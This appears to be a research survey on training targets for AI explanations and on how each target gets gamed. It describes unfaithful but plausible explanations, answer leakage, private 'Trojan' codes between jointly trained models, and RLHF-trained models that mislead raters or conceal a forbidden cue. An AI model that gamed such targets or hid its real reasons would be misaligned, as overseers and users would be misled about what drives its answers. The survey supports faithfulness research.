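# Choosing the optimization target for machine explanations and how each target gets gamed

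## What explainers are trained on and what counts as gaming

A machine explanation is a text, or sometimes a group of highlighted words, that sets out why an AI model (the explained model) produced a particular output. The explainer is the model that produces the explanation, which can be the explained model itself or a separate model trained for the job. Users read explanations to decide how far to trust an answer, and developers read them to find biases and shortcuts that the answers alone would not reveal.

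To train an explainer, developers have it generate explanations, score each one, and adjust the explainer so that high-scoring explanations become more likely. They have to choose what the score measures, and that quantity is the explainer's target. They can't directly measure the most natural target, agreement with the reasons that actually produced the output, because nobody has a list of those reasons to check against. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation, and for much the same reason nobody can write down the correct explanations as training data.

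Developers can observe a model's behaviour, for example by deleting a phrase from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use this observable influence as a stand-in for the model's internal computation. They note that it has no fixed answer key, because a phrase that sways one model may not affect another, and training can change what sways a model. However, developers may not need to relabel constantly. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models on fixed explanations derived from the behaviour of earlier versions. The models frequently ended up describing their own current behaviour better than the old behaviour behind the labels, as long as the two stayed sufficiently correlated. The labels still only record what a model did when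 its input changed, not why it did so.

Explainers come in three common forms. The explained model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought, or it can answer first and explain afterwards. Alternatively, a separate model can read the explained model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and put them into words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that chain of thought was not substantially better than after-the-fact explanations at letting readers anticipate what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would say, though they had expected it to be. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) jointly trains one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text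 alone. This avoids the need for examples where researchers already know what an activation contains, a need that had confined earlier trained describers to narrow data.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which much of the literature had conflated. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If the system behind a faithful and convincing explanation is replaced with one that decides differently, the same explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

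Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the ones to worry about. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A less plausible explanation might have made the judge more cautious.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it approximates a much larger computation, so a critic who looks for an unfaithful case will find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explainer is, and on which tasks and inputs.

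Gaming a target means scoring well on it without giving the explained model's actual reasons. This doesn't require intent, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If false accounts score well, the explainer will learn to produce them.

### The four targets

In the formulas below, x is the input, y is the explained model's answer, and e is the explanation. E[…] is an average over many cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

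The first target is human approval. People, or a model trained to imitate their preferences, give the explanation a rating R:

rating target = E[ R(x, y, e) ]

The second is forward simulation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes it as a test in which people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The predictor, a person or another model, is the simulator S:

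forward target = E[ 1{S(x, e) = y} − 1{S(x) = y} ]

The subtracted term, the no-explanation baseline, is the simulator's success without the explanation. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to related inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and the explanation gets credit only if the model says so.

The third target concerns a counterfactual edit, a specified change to the input that turns x into x′ and the answer into y′. The explanation should let the simulator predict the new answer. In the version of Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the simulator also sees the original answer:

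edit target = E[ 1{S(x, y, e, x′) = y′} − 1{S(x, y, x′) = y′} ]

Cheah and colleagues drop the simulator and give the explainer a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an inserted phrase that changed the answer, or omits one that didn't. If inserted phrases seldom change the answer, an explainer that never mentions them still scores high on accuracy. Hase and Potts therefore measure success on planted cues, such as a suggested answer, with the G-mean, √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of influenced answers that a reader of the explanation flags as influenced. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader leaves unflagged. The G-mean is zero for an explainer that always blames the cue or never does.

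The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" has changed. In the 2017 paper, it meant saying what would have to change for the model to give some desired output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), like most recent work, uses it to mean predicting the model's behaviour on an input that someone has already changed.

The fourth target is the quality of the decisions that people make with the explanation in front of them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an expected utility. With t for the true state of affairs, P(a | x, e) for the probability that a person chooses action a, and U for the value of that choice:

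decision target = E[ Σₐ P(a | x, e) · U(a, t) ]

When there are two options and U is 1 for the correct one, this is simply the probability that the person chooses correctly.

None of the four formulas has a term for what produced y. The edit target comes closest, since a difference between y and y′ shows that the edited part mattered. The decision target is the furthest away, because it doesn't include the explained model's answer. The reconstruction score that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use resembles forward simulation, except that the reader must recover an activation instead of the answer.

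For a given question and a fixed explained model, the baseline does not depend on the explanation, so subtracting it during training cannot change which of two explanations scores higher. The baseline matters when someone evaluates the finished explainer. If a simulator predicts 90% of answers with the explanations and 88% without them, the explanations helped it little.

### Reinforcement learning, reward models and Goodhart's law

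Most methods for raising these scores use reinforcement learning. The explainer samples several explanations for the same input, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the explainer unchanged. It generates n explanations and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer on pairs of responses. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) ranks ten sampled responses and uses the highest-ranked as the example to imitate and the lowest-ranked as the example to avoid.

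People cannot rate every sample in a long training run, so developers collect human choices between pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use it to do the scoring. Simulators replace human readers in the same way, and Shu and colleagues train a model of human decisions to replace human decision-makers. Each of these is a proxy, and optimizing a proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people set out to raise it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the law's best-known phrasing to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Exam marks are a common example, since they track knowledge well enough until the incentive to get high marks is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile.

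Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using one large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones on its choices. As they optimized against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of data. The attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far the model being trained may move from its starting point. Once K passes log M, further optimization adds no gain and risks a decline. More data helps slowly, because when data is the limit, doubling the gain under this formula requires raising M to its fourth power.

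This decline doesn't always happen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

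Training explainers can fail in two ways that call for different repairs. A reward model may mispredict what people would approve of, in which case more comparisons or less optimization will help. Or the target itself may be one that unfaithful explanations can satisfy, in which case even a reward model that predicts human approval perfectly can reward them. Ferreira and colleagues point out that human judges and reward models both see only the text, which does not show whether the explanation matches the decision process. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore does not fix the second failure.

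### Forms of gaming

Gaming takes six main forms:

- A pleasing story, which gives reasons that raters like and omits the ones that operated.
- A leaked answer, which raises prediction scores by giving away the output, the label leakage that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to control for.
- A private code, in which a reader trained jointly with the explainer decodes the answer from wording whose plain meaning is false.
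- A claim too vague to fail, which implies no particular answer on any input and so never meets a counterexample.
- Behaviour altered to fit the account, where training changes the explained model until a false description of it comes true.
- Good advice unrelated to the reasons, which helps people choose well and tells them nothing about the explained model.

Private codes are easiest to see in systems where one component highlights words and a second answers from the highlighted words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, observe that the first component could choose an answer and signal it by highlighting commas for one option and full stops for the other. They call this a Trojan explanation. It passes the usual test of faithfulness for such systems because the second component received only the highlighted text.

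Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as the share of a reader's predictions that are correct, counting only inputs for which the explanation lets the reader infer an answer. This definition rewards vagueness, because an evasive explanation implies nothing about most inputs and so has few chances to be wrong. Their measure of generality, which tracks how varied the counted inputs are, partly corrects for this.

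Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on faithfulness includes a hypothetical example of explanations that give good advice. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

It is doubtful whether altered behaviour belongs on the list. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train for consistency between what a model says about itself and what it does, and they change the behaviour on purpose when the stated principle is the one worth keeping. But an auditor who wanted to know how the model behaved before that training would see the same change as lost evidence.

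### A running case

One small invented example can illustrate all four targets. The model being explained answers 100 two-choice questions, and every prompt includes a suggested answer. The suggestion changes the model's answer on 30 questions, of which 20 become wrong and 10 become right. The suggestion doesn't change its answers to the other 70, and it gets 60 of those right. It therefore scores 70 out of 100, and would have scored 80 without the suggestions.

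These proportions are realistic. Hase and Potts's training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on 35% of questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and their held-out test cues changed its answers on 16%. They also used only two options per question, so that every changed answer moves clearly towards the cue or away from it.

Four explainers are used to explain this model's answers. The honest explainer attributes an answer to the suggestion only when the suggestion decided it. The silent explainer always bases its explanation on the question's content and never mentions the suggestion. The always-blaming explainer attributes every answer to the suggestion. The advocate gives arguments for the correct answer, whatever the explained model's answer was.

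| Questions | Number | Honest | Silent | Always-blaming | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion decided, answer wrong | 20 | blames the suggestion | argues for the model's answer | blames the suggestion | argues for the other answer |
| Suggestion decided, answer right | 10 | blames the suggestion | argues for the model's answer | blames the suggestion | argues for the model's answer |
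| Suggestion made no difference, answer right | 60 | gives the content that decided | argues for the model's answer | blames the suggestion | argues for the model's answer |
| Suggestion made no difference, answer wrong | 10 | gives the content that decided | argues for the model's answer | blames the suggestion | argues for the other answer |

If the silent explainer's arguments happen to be the real reasons on the 70 unaffected questions, it gives the same account as the honest explainer on those 70 and differs only on the 30 where the suggestion decided the answer. The always-blaming explainer agrees with the honest one only on those 30. The advocate differs from the silent explainer on the 30 questions that the model got wrong, where the advocate defends an option the model did not choose.

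Only part of the honest explainer's account can be checked in this invented case. Anyone can rerun the model without the suggestion and see whether the answer changes. But we are assuming that the content the explainer cites on the other 70 questions determined those answers. With a real model, someone would have to test that one edit at a time.

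## Training on human ratings of explanations

When developers fit a reward model R to people's choices between explanations, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability of a preference:

P(rater prefers e₁ to e₂) = σ( R(x, y, e₁) − R(x, y, e₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that 88% of raters will choose the higher-scoring explanation.

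Developers can use the fitted scores directly in best-of-n sampling. For direct preference optimization, they use the scores to pair a high-scoring explanation e⁺ with a low-scoring one e⁻, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(e⁺)/π₀(e⁺) ) − log( π(e⁻)/π₀(e⁻) ) ] )

π is the probability that the explainer now gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and a larger β keeps the explainer closer to where it started. The loss falls as e⁺ gains probability relative to e⁻.

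Neither formula depends on how the explained model reached y, so the explainer gets no reward for faithfulness itself. In the running example of 100 questions with suggested answers, the honest explainer loses under any simple rule that raters might follow. The table shows how many of each explainer's 100 explanations the raters would approve.

| What raters approve of | Honest | Silent | Always-blaming | Advocate |
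|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good argument for the model's answer | 70 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| A good argument for the correct answer | 60 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| An admission that the suggestion decided | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Raters who know the subject well prefer the advocate, which ignores the answer of the model it is meant to explain. Asking raters to reward candour doesn't help either, because they can't tell a false admission from a true one.

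### Arguments trained to win approval

The best-known human experiment on this kind of training is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick checks that people make. Then 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

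Training made the wrong outputs more convincing. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chat preferences, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within an argument, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

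These figures now need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model never received the passage. The model being trained received so little of it that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. That model could seldom earn reward by being right, so it was left with persuasion. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model with a longer context, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

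They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how much misleading behavior an ordinary training run produces. That seems right, and quoting the 2024 percentages as the normal effect of training on ratings would be a mistake.

The same flaw is much harder to remove, however, when people rate explanations of a model's reasons. Chandna and colleagues could fix the question-answering experiment because the passage contained the evidence for the right answer. A rater who reads a prompt, an answer and an explanation has no comparable record of what produced the answer, and so is always in the same position as a judge in that experiment who hasn't been given the story.

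The text that raters judge can also influence them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written rationales sway what both people and models find plausible. The researchers had language models argue for or against an answer in at most two sentences, whatever its merits, so the rationales carry no information about why any model chose the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a related example from a released product. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues attribute such failures in deployed systems to training on users' own feedback, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators.

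### Using a forbidden cue without mentioning it

Wen and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Ferreira and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by putting a useful cue in the prompt and telling the model not to use it. The model explained itself in a chain of thought.

In the "Math Book" set-up, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt also contains three problem statements and the solutions to two of them, including the problem the model has to answer, with an instruction not to use the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The sentence mentions someone's profession, such as toolmaker, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on gender stereotypes about professions.

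The researchers first tested how a reward model scored different explanations. A larger language model wrote three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems: a wrong one, a correct one that disclosed using the solutions, and a correct one that didn't mention them. When the prompt included the instruction not to use the solutions, the reward model scored the correct responses that disclosed using them lower than those that didn't. Without the instruction, it scored both kinds highly. Penalizing a model for breaking a rule is reasonable, but this reward model could detect the violation only when the explanation disclosed it.

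To measure reliance on the cue, Ferreira and colleagues ran each prompt again without it. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If accuracy or the rate of stereotyped answers is higher with the cue than without it, the cue influenced the answers, and the larger the difference, the more often faithful explanations should mention the cue. A separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, counted the explanations that acknowledged the cue. Its labels matched hand labels on 95% of a Math Book sample and 79% of a BiasQA sample, so the BiasQA acknowledgment rates are less certain.

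The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, used the cue before any further training. When it always chose the most likely next word, it solved 74.8% of the Math Book problems with the solution present and 56.7% without it, and it acknowledged using the solutions in 1.6% of responses.

The next table gives the effect of sampling 16 responses and keeping the one that scored highest with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Gemma.

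| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, solution present | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledged, solution present | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped, profession present | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: acknowledged, profession present | 23.3% | 30.3% |

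Selection raised Math Book accuracy to 93.6%, but it also raised accuracy when the solution was absent, because the reward model is fairly good at recognising correct mathematics. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, so the higher accuracy is not evidence of greater reliance on the solution. The fall in acknowledgments is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. After selection, the solution still had a large undisclosed influence.

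BiasQA is better evidence that selection made things worse. The reward model had little effect on the answers unless the profession was present, and the influence of the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgments rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues then used the reward models' rankings for direct preference optimization. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer that the cue favoured, gave a different kind of answer once the cue was removed, and never mentioned the cue. Training with Skywork-Gemma raised the rate of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA from 13.7% to 20.8%, while training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama left it almost unchanged at 13.2%. When the researchers took the majority answer of 16 samples instead, Skywork-Llama lowered the BiasQA rate from 14.1% to 9.8%. In Math Book, training with either reward model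 raised the rate for majority answers from 27.2% to about 34%.

So the damage depends on what a given reward model rewards, and a developer can't predict it from the training method alone. In the worst case, after training with Skywork-Gemma, the profession shifted the rate of stereotyped answers by 17.6 points, up from 4.8, while the model still acknowledged stereotypes in about 26% of responses. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results overall.

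### Telling the reward model about the cue

Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model evidence about what influenced the answer, which it otherwise lacks. For each response, they sampled another response to the same prompt with the cue removed and compared the two answers. If the comparison suggested that the cue had affected the answer, they added a sentence to the original response in which the model appeared to admit using the solutions or relying on stereotypes. The reward model, which did not need retraining, then scored the edited response.

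They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The simpler rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The stricter rule adds it only if the original answer is the one the cue favours and the new answer is not, so it requires knowing which answer the cue favours. The stricter rule should produce fewer false alarms, because a model that samples its responses will sometimes change its answer by chance.

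In best-of-16 selection, the stricter rule lowered the BiasQA stereotype rate from 72.4% to 57.5%, which removed 71% of the excess over the rate without the profession. It removed 41% of the excess in Math Book. The simpler rule removed 32% in BiasQA and 9% in Math Book. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the information about which responses had depended on the cue.

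The results of preference training were more uneven. These are the percentages of unfaithful explanations with Skywork-Gemma as the reward model:

| | Untrained | Ordinary reward model | Simpler rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasQA, single answer | 13.7 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| BiasQA, majority of 16 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| Math Book, single answer | 24.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
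| Math Book, majority of 16 | 27.2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 32.5 |

The repair more than undid the harm in BiasQA, but in Math Book the simpler rule failed and the stricter one barely helped. One likely reason is that a model can solve a hard problem in one attempt and miss it in the next without having looked at the solution, so the added sentence sometimes penalizes honest work. The model is also still rewarded for correct answers, and in Math Book using the cue is the surest way to get one.

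The repair penalizes using the cue rather than hiding it, because Ferreira and colleagues added the sentence whether or not the explanation had already acknowledged using the cue. In Math Book, the stricter rule reduced the cue's effect on accuracy from 23.9 points to 18.6, and acknowledgments also fell, from 4.3% to 2.9%. That is a good result for a developer who wants the model to follow the instruction, but it does little to help someone learn what the model relies on.

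The repair is harder to carry over to new material. On 300 questions about software principles, models trained on Math Book with the stricter rule relied on the supplied solutions about 2 points less in three of four comparisons, and no less in the fourth. Someone must also know in advance which cue to remove. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model look for sensitive attributes in each prompt and rewrite the prompt without them, but this would still miss any influence nobody had thought to list.

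### Imitating explanations that people wrote

Developers can also skip the ratings and train the explainer to reproduce explanations written by people. With h for the human explanation, the target becomes:

similarity target = E[ similarity(e, h) ]

For highlighted words, similarity to a human explanation can be measured as overlap with the words a person marked. For free text, developers usually train the explainer to give the human wording a high probability. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provided much of the data for this by collecting written explanations for a large dataset of sentence pairs. The task in that dataset is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

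The human explanation h doesn't change when the explained model does. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises this objection to every measure that compares explanations with prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model and may look nothing like the model's real mechanism. For the same reason, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built on human highlights, treats agreement with them as a measure of plausibility only. Annotators also explain why the correct answer is correct, but incorrect answers are often the ones that most need explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that human labels bias an evaluation towards what the model should have done.

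In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested models trained on human explanations from three datasets. They searched for a word or short phrase whose insertion changed the model's answer, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned it. In one example, adding "blue" before "suit" in "a tall person in a suit" changed the answer from neutral to contradiction, but the explanation was only that a man is not a tall person.

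Atanasova and colleagues found such an omission for 37% of test items in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE and 59% in CoS-E (the last two test common sense), counting only the model with the most failures on each dataset. These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because the search tried many insertions per item and needed only one to succeed. The study also had no comparison model trained without human explanations, so it shows that imitation did not prevent the omissions but not whether imitation caused them.

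Training an explainer to imitate human explanations most strongly rewards hiding the real influence on a decision when people would be embarrassed to write it down. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical classifier that reads a film review mentioning both "Iran" and "disappointed" and labels it negative because of the word "Iran". Annotators would avoid giving that reason, so a component trained to copy their highlights would mark "disappointed" instead, making an objectionable bias look like an innocent mistake.

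One might hope that training a model to give the right reasons would also make it use them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with image classifiers. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that tended to accompany particular classes: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The explanation was a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output, and an outline of the garment stood in for what a person would highlight. Training minimized a combined loss:

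loss = classification error + λ · mismatch(heat map, outline)

The weight λ sets how much the match counts. On average, penalties of this type moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heat map onto the garment, but they improved accuracy on images with scrambled shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Using the same outlines to blank out everything except the garment in training images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly where the shortcut and the garment occupied different parts of the picture.

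In one case a combination of these methods did make the classifier rely less on the corner square, but the heat maps shifted towards the garment more than the classifier's behaviour did. The maps became more plausible but scored lower on a test of faithfulness that altered pixels in order of the importance the maps assigned them. The original classifier's heat maps had highlighted the square, which that classifier did use. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as Goodhart's law, with agreement between heat map and outline as the proxy. Their images are synthetic and their explanations are not text, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

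Training on human explanations doesn't necessarily make an explainer less faithful. *REFER* (2023) varied the share of training examples with human highlights from 0.1% to 100% and found no clear relationship between that share and faithfulness. Training for faithfulness and plausibility together could improve both, but improving faithfulness required a separate term for it in the loss.

Another option is to keep training by imitation but change the source of the examples. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates which word most influenced a model's classification and inserts that word into a template to produce an explanation to imitate. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because the estimate can be wrong. They at least depend on the model being explained, but they may not fit other models, for the reason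 Cheah and colleagues give.

### Whether plausibility is worth pursuing

An accurate explanation is useless if nobody can follow it, and only people can say whether they follow it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that most authors include plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have, because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. Users in the research behind *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cared more about practical comprehensibility than technical accuracy and never asked how the algorithm worked. But one of the experts in the same research warned that in critical medical uses a false explanation may be the deadlier problem.

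Raters also catch real faults, as Wen and colleagues' readers did when an argument changed sides halfway through. A good explanation can also be evidence of competence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a model relying on accidental patterns in the sentence-pair data could produce correct labels much more easily than correct explanations. A model that explains well has therefore probably learned more of the task. This is a reason to trust the model in general, but it doesn't show what decided any particular answer.

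Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal. They note that people explain things for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame, to check someone's understanding and to persuade. Persuasion serves the person giving the explanation. Someone who asks a model for its reasons wants to understand the decision, not to be convinced that it was right, even when it was. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider plausibility an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of a good explanation. If readers can follow the steps the model took, they can judge for themselves whether those steps were sensible. An explainer trained to make the steps look sensible takes that judgment away from them, and when the answer is wrong, its explanation comes closer to deliberately misleading them.

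This argument is strong against maximizing approval but weaker against asking raters to judge clarity. Raters can tell whether an explanation is readable, consistent and relevant to the question without knowing how the model works. Asking them whether the reasons are good is a problem, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision should score poorly on that question. This favours using ratings to reject unreadable explanations and some other measure to choose among the readable ones.

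*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) comes close to this arrangement. The researchers trained models so that the parts of the input that influenced an explanation would match the parts that influenced the answer, and used human ratings only to check that the explanations hadn't gotten worse. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. With scores so near the maximum, the check could reveal serious damage but not small differences. The researchers didn't ask the annotators to judge the match, because reading the explanations wouldn't reveal it.

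## Training explanations to let others predict the model's answers

Raters can approve a false explanation and never learn that it was false. Forward simulation can expose such errors because readers use the explanation to predict the explained model's answer, and the developer compares the prediction with the real one. Pres and colleagues define a useful explanation by this test and use it as a basis for training. In their example, a model accurately reports that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but the report lets readers predict which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

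The simulator predicts each answer twice, first from the question alone and then with the explanation as well. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 otherwise. The forward target is the average of these scores. In the running example of 100 questions with suggested answers, suppose the simulator knows the subject and, without an explanation, predicts that the model will answer correctly. It is right 70 times. The advocate argues for the correct answer whatever the model said, so the simulator's predictions don't change and the advocate scores 0, although expert raters liked it best. The honest explainer raises the number of right predictions to 100, because when it says the suggestion decided the answer, the simulator can look up the suggestion in the prompt. The silent explainer also raises the number to 100, because it always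 argues for the model's answer. The simulator can read the answer off these arguments without learning that the suggestion decided 30 of the answers.

### From the same question to related ones

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* proposed forward simulation as a simplified test that lay people could take when experiments with real users were too hard to arrange. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations make the test trivial. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around one input to show how much each word or variable counted, but its output also includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the model's answer.

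Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones they saw explained. Participants studied 16 examples of a classifier's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The test inputs were balanced between cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong, so nobody could do well just by giving the correct label. Participants also had to predict every case, so a method couldn't look good by covering only a few.

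Few of the five explanation methods helped people predict the model's answers. In more than 2,100 responses from trained undergraduates, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on records of people's incomes. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised it by 9.5 points when the test inputs were edited versions of the explained ones. No method clearly helped with film reviews. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed smaller benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

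Chen and colleagues applied this approach to free-text explanations. For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions, and a reader inferred the answer to each question if the explanation implied one. Precision is the share of inferred answers that match the model's actual answers, and generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers could be inferred.

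In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it led readers to predict the wrong answer.

On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84%. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.01), although annotators agreed moderately about which explanations were plausible (0.39). Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval may not fix low precision, and suggested using reinforcement learning to optimize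 a language-model simulator's score directly. Hase and Potts's Counterfactual Simulation Training does something similar with edited inputs.

Precision has two weaknesses as a target. First, it isn't compared with how well readers predict the model's answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and gave correct answers might not have done much worse. Second, it overlooks omissions. The related questions are based on the explanation, so if an explanation never mentions a suggested answer, anyone writing those questions is unlikely to vary the suggestion. An explainer that omits the suggestion could therefore score well on precision as long as the arguments it gave held up on similar questions.

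### Explanations that give the answer away

When the simulator predicts the answer to the same question being explained, the explanation that scores best is "the answer is B", which makes every prediction correct but gives no reasons. Banning all explanations that leak the answer would be too strict, because it is hard to justify an answer without revealing it. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, the common-sense dataset, and 97% in e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs.

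Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) instead measures the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't. They train a simulator on the explained model's answers and randomly hide the question or the explanation during training, so that it learns to predict from either one or from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. LAS is the plain average of the two groups' gains, however many explanations each group contains:

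LAS = ½ · (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak:

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Correct predictions with the explanation | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Gain in percentage points | 30 | −10 | 26 |

The ordinary gain is 26 points, but LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points. LAS gives each non-leaking explanation nine times the weight of each leaking one, so it reflects the harm done by the ten non-leaking ones. Something similar happened with a model that wrote its e-SNLI explanations without conditioning them on its answer. The simulator was right 94% of the time with these explanations, but their LAS was −15.8 because the non-leaking ones tended to mislead it. Human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on the same data and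 14.7 on CoS-E.

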